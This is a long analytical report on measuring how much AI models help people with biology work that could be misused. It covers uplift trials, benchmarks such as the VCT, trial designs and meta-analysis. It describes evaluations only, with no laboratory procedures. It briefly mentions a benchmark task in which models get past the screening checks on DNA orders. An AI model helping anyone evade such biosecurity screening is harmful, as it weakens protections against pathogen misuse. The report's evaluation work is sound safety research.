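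The same reasoning doesn't automatically apply to a null result from an uplift trial, because people without the model may get better tools too. Extra features can also hinder users, as the overlong answers did at Los Alamos. Even a precise estimate is a lower bound on later uplift only if the tools available without the model stay the same, new ways of using the model don't make people less successful, and the trial was no more favourable to the model than real life.

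Trials often don't meet that last condition. The wet-lab participants had training and models without safety filters, so the result may overstate how much help most people would get. The filters may have mattered little in mid-2025, since 89.6% of the participants who had models in Zhang and colleagues' study showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. They could matter more with a current model that blocks more requests.

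Giving participants a fully equipped laboratory could bias the trial's result in either direction. If most people would fail to set up a laboratory whatever advice they had, the trial overstates how many more people would succeed with a model's help. If models are good at helping people choose and obtain equipment, the trial misses part of their benefit. METR's researcher says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

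Whether the trial's result is too low or too high probably depends on the user. A determined person with an unfiltered mid-2025 model, better software and months of practice could probably get more help from it than the trial's participants did, while a casual user of a filtered chatbot might get less.

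## Can benchmarks stand in for human trials between one trial and the next?

Researchers can run a benchmark on a new model within hours, faster than any human trial. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report before the public release on 17 November. The laboratory work alone in the 2025 wet-lab trial took eight weeks. If benchmark scores reliably showed how much a model helps people, researchers could run an occasional trial and use benchmarks to update its result for each new model.

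Benchmarks can already show whether a newer model has overcome a particular weakness, but nobody has yet established what change in uplift a change in score corresponds to.

### What each kind of evidence costs

The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a broad set of questions about biology research, cost about $2.9 million, so a large trial can be cheaper than a benchmark. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts benchmarks at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars each, compared with millions for a trial large enough to be informative. Each comparison favours its author's own kind of work, since METR's comes from a researcher on the trial and SecureBio builds benchmarks, including the VCT.

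How long a benchmark stays useful also matters more than its price. METR's researcher argues that much of a benchmark's value came from confirming that models could not beat experts, and that models now beat most benchmarks within months. Replacing a $0.4 million benchmark every six months would cost $0.8 million a year, and replacing one as expensive as LAB-Bench that often would cost $5.8 million a year. Two wet-lab trials a year would cost $3.8 million at the 2025 price.

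SecureBio is less worried about having to replace benchmarks. It argues that they typically last a few model generations, and that researchers can link an old benchmark to its successor by running both on some of the same models. Linking them would preserve a continuous record of how models compare, but it would not restore the reassurance that the old one gave while models were still failing it.

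### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT has 322 questions about practical virology, with a focus on troubleshooting experiments. Some include images, and many depend on knowledge that people usually pick up in a laboratory. According to Cai, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched the median virologist. In early 2025, the year the test came out, o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, so the VCT was already out of date as a way of showing that leading models knew less than experts.

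In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-6 Astra later reached about 58%, and in early December SecureBio reported about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, excluding questions the model refused. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on a revised version of the test that SecureBio had made harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts are unlikely to explain much of its score.

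A score of 52% is more than twice the experts' average of about 22%, though it would be poor in most exams. Scores are low mainly because each question comes with four to ten statements, and candidates get no marks unless they select every true statement and no false ones.

If a candidate judges each of a question's five statements correctly 74% of the time, and the mistakes are unrelated to each other, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. A candidate who is right about 88% of statements would score 53%, and one who is right about 91% would score 62%. On these assumptions, the average expert and the best models of late 2026 are about 17 percentage points apart on single statements, although their test scores differ by nearly 40 points.

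The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. They could look things up but could not use AI or ask colleagues, and many answered only some of the questions. A virologist with a failed experiment can take longer, ask a colleague and look at the samples again, so outscoring every expert on the VCT doesn't show that a model is a better virologist than all of them.

The VCT can still distinguish between models, though no longer between the best models and experts. The meaning of a difference of a few points is less clear, partly because similar tests give conflicting results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and slightly higher on a test about high-concern pathogens, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. Someone using these scores to update an old trial's findings could conclude that uplift had risen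 or fallen, depending on the test.

### From a model's score to a person's

In a trial by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, Zhang and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of models working alone with the scores of novices who used those models.

The study used eight benchmarks. The ten participants who alternated between the two conditions answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, and most did one long computing task each.

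The trial's overall figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), so it is larger than the ratio of the success rates. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to roughly three and a half times the original rate. That is a large gain by either measure, although about five in six answers were still wrong.

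| Tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions about high-concern pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with models did better than experts on the VCT, where experts averaged 22.2%, and on the pathogen questions, where experts averaged 31.0%. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. But the novices' results on these three tests come from the group of only ten people. Some of the trial's participants also had experience evaluating language models, so they may have been better at using AI than most people who know little biology.

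Models helped on every one of the eight benchmarks except the long virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that task was based on, so the control group already had the most useful source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. A model's score on the task would not have shown how much the paper alone could help a novice.

In this trial, the share of the models' score that novices achieved varied widely, so researchers can't easily convert one score into the other. Novices got about half the models' score in molecular biology and about 70% of it on LAB-Bench. On the pathogen questions, they matched the models' average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found questions from that exam online, and leaked answers may explain part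 of the novices' lead.

The novices were also poor judges of when they were right. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were correct only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. A confident wrong answer scores the same on a benchmark as a hesitant one, but in a laboratory, someone who is sure of bad advice may spend days following it.

### Do changes in scores predict changes in uplift?

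Medical trials are also slow and expensive. Finding out whether a drug prevents strokes can take years, so researchers often measure its effect on blood pressure instead. They call this substitute a surrogate endpoint.

A good surrogate must correlate with the outcome that matters, and changing the surrogate must predict a change in that outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed them, but a large trial of two of the drugs found that patients taking either one were more likely to die than those taking a placebo.

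For AI, the benchmark score would be the surrogate and people's success with a model would be the outcome. SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", an idea it adapts from the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection. To establish one, researchers would need to run similar trials with several models. They could then check whether the models with the largest benchmark gains also produced the largest gains in uplift.

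Too few wet-lab trials exist to tell whether benchmarks can stand in for them. SecureBio considers only the 2025 trial large enough, and a single trial cannot show how uplift changes over time. A second trial would provide one change to compare with benchmark scores. If it found greater uplift, almost any benchmark would seem to have predicted the increase, because scores on most benchmarks rise over time. METR's researcher notes that scores in different fields are often closely correlated, so a programming test might appear to predict uplift as well as a virology test.

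A second trial might not show clearly whether uplift had changed. The margin of error for end-to-end completion in the 2025 trial was about eight percentage points either way. If the second trial were similarly precise, the margin of error for the difference between the two results would be about 12 points, nearly twice the control group's success rate of 6.6%.

The evidence so far is discouraging. Benchmark scores in early 2025 suggested that models could give expert-level advice, but in Active Site's trial, the group with models did slightly worse than the control group at completing all three core tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the paper on that trial, describes a "considerable gap" between digital benchmarks and what models achieved in the laboratory. A benchmark that exaggerates uplift could still be useful if its scores rose and fell with uplift. Anthropic's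 planning trials come closest to testing this. Measured helpfulness dipped with Claude Opus 4.6 even though VCT scores rose, but the trials were too small to settle the question.

Even a benchmark that resembles the laboratory work can be misleading. Novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues made their largest gain on the computer task of designing DNA fragments. Rodriguez and colleagues report that on the related DNA puzzle in the wet-lab trial, just under half of the people with models who requested materials ended up with a workable choice. The puzzles were different, and the first group could program, which may explain much of the contrast. Still, a prediction of the second result based on the first would have been far too optimistic.

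SecureBio also suggests a narrower and more promising method, in which researchers identify where trial participants went wrong and then test whether newer models give better advice at those points. Rodriguez and colleagues have done part of this for 2026 models, and developers could repeat the check on every new model.

### Harder and more practical tests

As older benchmarks have become too easy for models, researchers have built new ones that are closer to real work. LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, is substantially harder and adds open-ended questions and tasks in which a model must find the relevant source itself.

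Other tests require a model to produce something that works. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on designing DNA fragments, getting past the checks that companies run on DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. Software scores the results, so researchers can repeat the test quickly. All the models beat the median expert on the tasks they agreed to do. On the robot task, two models had perfect scores in all ten attempts, while the experts averaged 20%. The experts were biologists with at least two years of Python experience, and some lost marks through programming errors, so the gap partly reflects programming skill.

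Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the program for joining pieces of DNA, and a person gave it photographs of the equipment and any error messages. The DNA assembled correctly in all three experiments. This is better evidence of practical ability than answers to more questions would be, because the result depended on what happened to the DNA. But three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 30%. The team also used a commercial kit with its supplied test DNA, which removed the puzzle that had stopped many novices in the wet-lab trial. The experiments had no control group, so they could not measure uplift either.

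Some of the newest tests cover the judgment that laboratory work requires. Reilly and colleagues tested models on 20 laboratory decisions, using criteria based on what each laboratory had decided to do next. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Scores this low leave more room to measure progress, though a model might lose marks for a reasonable plan that the laboratory had not chosen.

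OpenAI created BioBasicsBench, its November 2026 test of routine laboratory tasks, on the grounds that images selected for scientific papers may be clearer than those scientists see every day. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI built the 100 tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. They include microscope images, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. Such tasks are much closer to the help that novices needed when an experiment failed. But the benchmark still gives the model the images, whereas many of the wet-lab participants never uploaded one.

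OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes another set of research tasks, written and reviewed by experts, and criticises earlier benchmarks for focusing on narrow fields or isolated skills. OpenAI has also begun using unpublished results, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which models predict the outcomes of experiments.

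The same system card covers Sequitur Research's simulation of several weeks of laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to design experiments on harmless organisms, operate simulated instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. The simulation comes closer to testing end-to-end completion than separate questions do, but it assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility. OpenAI says it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift. A more realistic test can measure something closer to the outcome that matters, but researchers still have to find out how its scores relate to that outcome.

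### What a low score can rule out

In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Epoch AI found that companies rarely ran each other's private tests, so outsiders could usually compare their models only on benchmarks that were already saturated.

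Epoch AI also doubted that some popular benchmarks measured anything an attacker would need. In one part of LAB-Bench, for example, models look for errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, resembled a science quiz. Epoch AI thought the VCT was substantially more informative than either, but was still sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions. It also criticised developers for describing their other tests so briefly that readers often had to take the results on trust.

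Epoch AI considered a low benchmark score a good sign that a model added little risk, but a high score highly ambiguous. SecureBio defends benchmarks on similar grounds, provided that the model had good enough tools and prompts to give it a fair chance to show what it can do.

This is a good defence of testing smaller or older models, and of building new tests that the best models still fail. It is much less reassuring about a model that has already outscored every expert.

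A score below the expert average doesn't rule out uplift for novices. With only the internet, the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues scored about 5% on the VCT. A model that scored 15% would be clearly worse than the average expert, but a novice who copied its answers would score three times as high as those novices did. If a project fails without expert-level advice at every step, the extra correct answers may not help anyone finish it. But if some steps need only moderately good advice, a developer who starts worrying about novices only once models match experts will start too late.

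## How can trials be designed so that model generations can be compared?

Researchers need several comparable human trials to check whether benchmark scores rise and fall with uplift. But two trials a year apart usually differ in more than the model, because search engines and people's experience with AI change too.

To compare model generations, researchers could repeat the same trial at regular intervals, keep one trial open and add new models to it, include an old model in every trial as a reference, or test an old model directly against a new one and omit the group without AI.

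### Repeating the same trial

The simplest design uses the same tasks, pass marks and rules in every trial. About every six months, researchers recruit new novices and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best current models. METR's researcher on the wet-lab trial proposes a schedule like this, partly to check the benchmarks that developers run between trials.

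Because each repeat has its own control group, better search engines or abler recruits don't automatically look like an effect of the model. The drawback is the number of people it takes. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without the model and q is the rate with it. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the control group completed all three core tasks, so p is 0.066. METR's researcher gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift a future trial might find, which would make q 0.216. The bracket is then 0.231 and the squared difference is 0.0225, so n is about 81. If a model only doubled the success rate, to 13.2%, the squared difference would be 0.0044 and n would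 be about 318.

| Success rate with the model | People per group, 0.05 standard | People per group, 0.005 standard |
|---|---|---|
| 21.6% (up 15 points) | About 80 | About 140 |
| 13.2% (doubled) | About 320 | About 540 |

The last column uses the stricter standard that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new causal claims. A repeat of the 2025 trial at the same size, with 76 or 77 people in each group, would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point uplift at the ordinary standard, but less than a 30% chance of detecting a doubling.

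The group sizes in the table are for measuring uplift within one trial. Detecting a change in uplift since 2025 is harder, because the 2025 result is itself uncertain and a new trial can't reduce that uncertainty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point change, the new trial would need at least 160 people in each group, twice as many as in the table. Even a new trial of unlimited size would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if uplift had changed by about 11 points or more.

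Repeated trials may also disagree for reasons other than chance or better models. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses a 2025 trial in which METR measured how AI tools affected software developers' speed. If effects varied from one study to another as much as they do in medicine and economics, a repeat could find anything from a 55% cut in working time to a 193% increase, even with no progress in AI. The range would probably be narrower for a biology trial repeated with the same tasks in the same laboratory, since medical and economic studies often differ in both. But such variation is still a good reason not to infer a trend from two results.

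### Adding models to a trial that stays open

METR's researcher also suggests a continuous trial when policymakers need constant evidence. The team would recruit a few novices every week and randomly assign each to one of the available options, always including internet access only. When a developer released an important model, the team would add it as an option. It could stop assigning people to older models once it had enough results for them.

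Testing several models in the same trial would save much of the preparation. According to METR's researcher, most of the costs are fixed, and adding a model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants. But each added model leaves fewer participants for the other groups, which makes differences harder to detect. If Hong and colleagues had split their 153 people into three groups instead of two, their chance of detecting a 15-point difference between any two groups would have fallen from nearly 80% to about 60%.

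Medical researchers have run trials like this for years and call them platform trials. In Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments, hospitals randomly assigned patients to one of several drugs or to usual care alone, and the organisers added and dropped drugs during the trial. In June 2020 the trial showed that a steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. Doctors soon made it part of usual care, so later control patients received better treatment than those who had joined in the spring. Comparing patients on a newly added drug with the spring's control patients would have counted some of dexamethasone's benefit as the new drug's.

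An open AI trial would have the same problem. Suppose 10% of the control group succeeds in the first six months and 20% in the next six, because search engines have improved. Researchers add a model halfway through, and 25% of its users succeed. The model seems to add 10 points when its users are compared with the whole control group (25% against an average of 15%), but 5 when they are compared with the people who joined the control group in the same months.

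The safe solution is to compare each group only with control participants from the same period, but this gives up the large shared control group that makes the design attractive. Statisticians can instead estimate the drift and adjust for it, but they usually have to assume that it affected every group equally. That assumption is doubtful here because a better search engine may help people who have only a search engine far more than people who also have a chatbot.

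*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to use participants from an earlier trial, for software that predicts which patients are at high risk of a disease. If the old and new versions of the software put a patient in the same category, the patient would get the same care under either, so the result from the old trial can count in the new one. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this reduced the number of new patients needed by 46.6%.

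The method would be hard to use with chatbots. Two models seldom give the same answer, and each answer affects what the person asks and does next, so an eight-week laboratory trial would have no equivalent of two matching predictions. The method might work for a single decision, such as which DNA pieces to request, when both models recommend the same pieces.

### Keeping an old model as a reference

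A trial can have three groups. One uses only the internet, one uses an old model that stays the same from trial to trial, and one uses the newest model. For example, researchers could run a trial with the old model and repeat it a year later with a new model added.

| Group | Success in the first trial | Success a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 7% | 9% |
| Old model | 10% | 15% |
| New model | (not yet released) | 24% |

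Uplift rose 12 points between the trials, from 3 with the old model to 15 with the new one. Three of those points appeared with the old model too, whose uplift rose from 3 to 6, perhaps because people had become better at using chatbots. The other 9 points are the gap between the two models in the later trial. Without an old-model group in that trial, a reader would credit the new model with all 12 points. The 9-point gap is also the most trustworthy number in the table, because it compares people whom the researchers assigned at random in the same trial.

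The three-group design also needs fewer people than running a new two-group trial and comparing it with the 2025 result. With about 80 people in each group, or 240 in all, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap between the old and new models if about 6.6% of the old model's users succeeded. The two-group trial would need at least 320 people to detect a 15-point change in uplift.

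*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheaper design for software that uses an estimate as the fixed reference. Researchers would choose about 50 programming tasks, estimate how long each would have taken a person in 2022 without AI, and then pay people to do them with each new AI system. If the tasks took an hour each on average, testing a new system would cost around $10,000.

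An estimate of 2022 performance may be far off, but the error matters less when comparing models. If people need ten hours for a job with one model and five with the next, they work twice as fast with the later model, whether the job would have taken 40 hours or 80 in 2022. The more serious problem is that different people would test each model at different times, so participants' growing experience with AI would look like improvement in the models. The low price also depends on short tasks, whereas a wet-lab participant may spend weeks on one attempt.

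### Testing an old model against a new one

Researchers can also leave out the group without AI. They assign people at random to an old model or a new one, give everyone the same task and internet access, and compare the results. This design needs two groups instead of three, and both benefit equally from any improvement in search engines.

Comparing two chatbots in the same trial could reduce the effect of participants' expectations. Paskov and colleagues report that participants in uplift trials nearly always know whether they have AI, so some of the measured benefit may come from what they believe it can do. If both chatbots had identical interfaces, researchers could avoid telling participants which model they had. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends identical interfaces so that differences in app design are not mistaken for differences between models.

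In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* reported a pilot of this design outside biology. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had achieved after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 (8 ÷ 4.4).

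The pilot shows that the method can directly compare two generations of models, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working alone. The ratio of 1.8 also applies to only one task and one target, and it might have been different if METR had measured the time needed to reach an easier or harder one.

A biology version would face several further problems. A computer can time a program within minutes and give every participant a precise score, but only nine of the 153 people in the wet-lab trial completed all three core tasks, which leaves few finishing times to compare. It would help to measure success at several points along a procedure instead of only at the end, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. This would also keep a series of trials useful for longer, because the earlier steps can already show differences, while a final result that almost nobody achieves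 leaves room for later models to improve on it.

Speed is also a less useful measure in a laboratory, because a model can't make cells grow faster. Suppose a task takes 20 days, with 12 spent waiting for cells to grow and eight spent working. A model that halves the working time reduces the total to 16 days, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. For misuse, whether a person can finish the task at all matters more than how fast they finish it.

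The test would also need unfiltered copies of both models from their developers, since a new model that blocks more biology questions could otherwise seem less helpful than the old one.

Finally, comparing two models cannot show whether either has reached a developer's capability threshold, because those thresholds compare a model with older tools or with no generative AI. Researchers could start with the result of an early trial that had a control group, then add the measured gain from each model to the next. But the uncertainty would grow with each step. If four estimates with independent errors each had a margin of error of 10 points, their total would have a margin of about 20.

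### What else changes between trials

Random assignment makes the groups within one trial comparable, but it doesn't protect against leaked tasks. The paper by Hong and colleagues describes the goal and pass mark of each laboratory task, and later analysts have published accounts of where people went wrong. A developer may include this material in a new model's training data, which would help the new model's users but not the old model's. Some studies have this weakness from the start, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, where two of the benchmarks (LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam) already had public answers.

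Researchers can replace a leaked task with a new one of the same kind, such as a different DNA puzzle. They then have to show that the new task is equally hard, which they could do by giving the old task to some of the control group and the new one to the rest.

Old models can also disappear or change. In the cybersecurity study that Paskov and colleagues heard about, the model had begun to refuse many more requests under the same name. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to fix the model version, which helps while a study is running. But a reference group needs the same version for years, and if the model runs on the developer's computers, only the developer can guarantee that. An open-weight model would be a safer reference, even if it isn't among the best models, because researchers can keep their own unchanged copy of it and the software around it.

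Participants' skill with AI will also change, and a few hours of training, as in the wet-lab trial, cannot make a beginner as skilled as a daily user. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested measuring this skill at the start, then either balancing the groups for it or adjusting the results for it. If every trial used the same skill test, researchers could also compare people of similar skill in different years.

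The control group's internet is harder to keep the same. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries and every other AI tool they knew of, both on the participants' laptops and on the network. A later team that does the same will have a control group comparable to the 2025 one, but fewer and fewer people use the internet without AI. A team that allows ordinary search will measure what a model adds to the tools people already use, and its uplift figures may fall even as people's abilities rise. A team could report both measures by using two control groups, which would require about 80 more participants.

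### When people will not work without AI

A trial also needs people willing to be in the control group, and METR has already had trouble finding them among software developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers no longer trusted their experiment.

In METR's first study, in early 2025, experienced developers chose tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a similar study that August with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

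The change is in the direction we would expect if the tools had improved, but the participants and tasks had changed too. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) describes surveys in which 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

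Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take five hours each with or without AI, and the other four each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI therefore cuts the total for all ten from 110 hours to 38. If the developer holds back the four that AI speeds up, the study will show no time savings from AI.

METR thinks its new estimates are probably too low for this reason, and calls them only very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown. It suggests shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks as possible remedies. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also stop people from holding back tasks, but METR expects that even more developers would refuse to join. The November pilot avoided the problem by using a fixed task and giving everyone a model.

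Biology trials have been less exposed to this problem so far. Participants in the wet-lab trial could not choose which tasks to submit, and most were students with no established way of working in a laboratory. Twelve people in the control group and 13 in the group with models dropped out or missed too many sessions, so lack of AI does not seem to have driven people away in 2025. Trials with professional biologists who use AI every day would probably run into METR's problem sooner.

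Some people in the control group may use AI anyway. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. Other interviewees suggested a period after the study when participants could admit to this without penalty, so that researchers could remove their results. They also warned that bonuses for success, which make participants try as hard as a real attacker might, give the control group a reason to cheat.

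### What a later team would need to know

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people for interviews, and 16 agreed. Those 16 were mostly at American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The sample size a study needs depends on the outcome it measures, but 110 people would be too few even for the 15-point example above, which needs about 160 in total.

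Several of the interviewees' proposals would make later comparisons easier. The interviewees wanted shared collections of tasks, so that each team would not have to invent its own, and common rules for what a control group may use. They also wanted developers to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers, through secure access if necessary. Most of this requires organisations to cooperate, and a team that wants to publish quickly has little reason to spend months making its study useful to the next team. Nobody has yet tested how well the proposals would work together.

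*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for developers who publish the results of chemical and biological tests of their models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up after consulting 23 experts. Developers who follow it should report the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. If they compare the model with people, they should also report who those people were, how they recruited them and how they performed.

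Such details would have clarified parts of the existing record, including what Anthropic meant by a margin of ±13 points in its Claude Opus 4 trial. The checklist also asks developers to predict how models will perform in the near future and to say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. A later team could then check a prediction made for a specific date instead of guessing what the original claim was meant to cover.

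McCaslin and colleagues wrote their main checklist for benchmarks and gave only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, in an appendix. The checklist covers how well developers report a test, not the quality of the test. For a human trial, it would need at least two more items to cover how much practice the participants had with AI and whether the control group's search engine showed AI summaries.

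## Can different studies be combined into one trend?

Researchers can combine uplift trials into one trend only if the trials measure roughly the same thing, and most don't. Benchmark scores are easier to combine because many models answer the same questions. But these scores measure what models can do, and the trend in what people achieve with those models may be different.

### Eleven results from nine trials

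A mid-2026 literature review counted 11 uplift trials in biology, but its search was not systematic and it left out Meta's trial of Llama 3. The count also appears to come from a table that lists the RAND and OpenAI trials twice each, under two levels of experience, so the 11 entries cover only nine trials. Splitting OpenAI's trial is reasonable because its experts and students formed separate groups, but RAND's main comparison provides only one result.

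Pooling requires comparable people, tasks, alternatives and outcome measures. Six of the nine trials are enough to show how far apart they are.

| Trial | People | Task | Alternative | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Researchers in teams | Attack plan, seven weeks | Internet of 2023 | 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale |
| OpenAI | Biology experts and students | Five research questions, up to five hours | Internet | 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) points higher out of ten |
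| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Ten novices | Three-day wet-lab task | Internet; specialist help if stuck | Three of five finished at the first attempt, against one of five |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of wet-lab tasks | Internet without AI summaries | 5.2% completed all core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Test questions and computing tasks | Internet without AI summaries | Odds of a right answer 4.16 times as high |
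| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5) | Biologists with doctorates | Written laboratory protocol | Internet | Average score 1.97 times as high |

Even the meaning of "uplift" varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, RAND researchers have used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AISI links it to harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. A collection of published "uplift" figures could therefore include some from studies with no human participants.

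Statisticians can convert some of these results to a common measure, but that doesn't make the studies comparable. The odds ratio is 4.16 in the trial by Zhang and colleagues and about 0.78 for completing all three core tasks in the wet-lab trial. The simplest kind of meta-analysis, which averages studies and gives precise ones more weight, gives a combined odds ratio of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues' trial gets 89% of the weight, although it had far fewer participants. Its estimate is more precise, partly because some participants answered many questions, while each wet-lab participant counted as a single success or failure. Such an average would usually give quick computer-based tasks more weight than the laboratory work that matters more.

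A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, so it weights the two trials more evenly. It gives an odds ratio of about 2.0, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 10. Neither 3.5 nor 2.0 estimates the effect on any one task the participants did.

Even similar studies can be hard to combine. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools 11 results from ten studies of programming education. The average gain was 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Chance would not explain about 86% of the variation among the results. Those studies all measured learning, whereas the tasks in the biology trials range from answering questions to growing cells.

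After their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of pursuing statistical power or a yes-or-no test. On that view, the lack of a pooled figure is not a great loss. Good descriptions would help researchers decide which trials are similar enough to combine. But if every team took this advice, researchers would have little to combine and could not tell whether the changes described were larger than chance would produce.

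### Did uplift fall between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's expert trials are a more promising basis for a trend. In each trial, the company asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for producing a particular virus, and the task was apparently the same each time. Graders scored each protocol and counted how many of 18 possible mistakes it contained, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

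Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an average score of 0.668 with the model, 1.97 times the control group's average. The mid-2026 review gives scores of 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 without it, a ratio of 1.73, so uplift seems to have fallen.

The Mythos Preview figures are less certain. Anthropic shows the average scores only in a chart, which also includes the Opus 4.5 trial. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that part of the system card, gives a control average of 0.27. If that is the right control average, the ratio is 2.4, and uplift rose. The two summaries may have taken their figures from different control groups.

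| Model | Average score | Control group's average | Ratio | Fatal mistakes, out of 18 | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.6 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.64 | 0.37 or 0.27 | 1.73 or 2.4 | 4.3 | 3 |

The control averages in the first three rows come from dividing each model's score by its ratio. The ratio rose only from 1.82 with Opus 4 to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, but the gap between the model and control groups grew by almost half, from 0.22 to 0.33. The later control group had twice as many days and scored higher, which held the ratio down.

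Anthropic was right to compare each model with the control group from its own trial. If it had used the earlier control group for Opus 4.5, the ratio would have been about 2.4, above the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had chosen beforehand as an important sign of growing ability.

Even if 1.73 is correct, it is weak evidence that Mythos Preview helped less than Opus 4.5. About two-thirds of the fall would come from the higher control average in the Mythos Preview trial, since dividing Opus 4.5's score of 0.668 by that average, 0.37, gives 1.81. That control group had only six people. The rest of the fall would come from a drop of 0.03 in the score with a model, which could easily be chance, since ten people used Opus 4.5 and 12 used Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group also had one day less.

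However, the count of fatal mistakes fell from 5.8 with Opus 4.5 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The best evidence of improvement is within the later trial, where people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal mistakes, more than those using Mythos Preview. Both groups had three days, so extra time cannot explain the difference, though chance might.

The highest possible ratio also falls as the control group improves. It is 2.7 with a control average of 0.37, but would be 1.67 if better search tools raised that average to 0.6.

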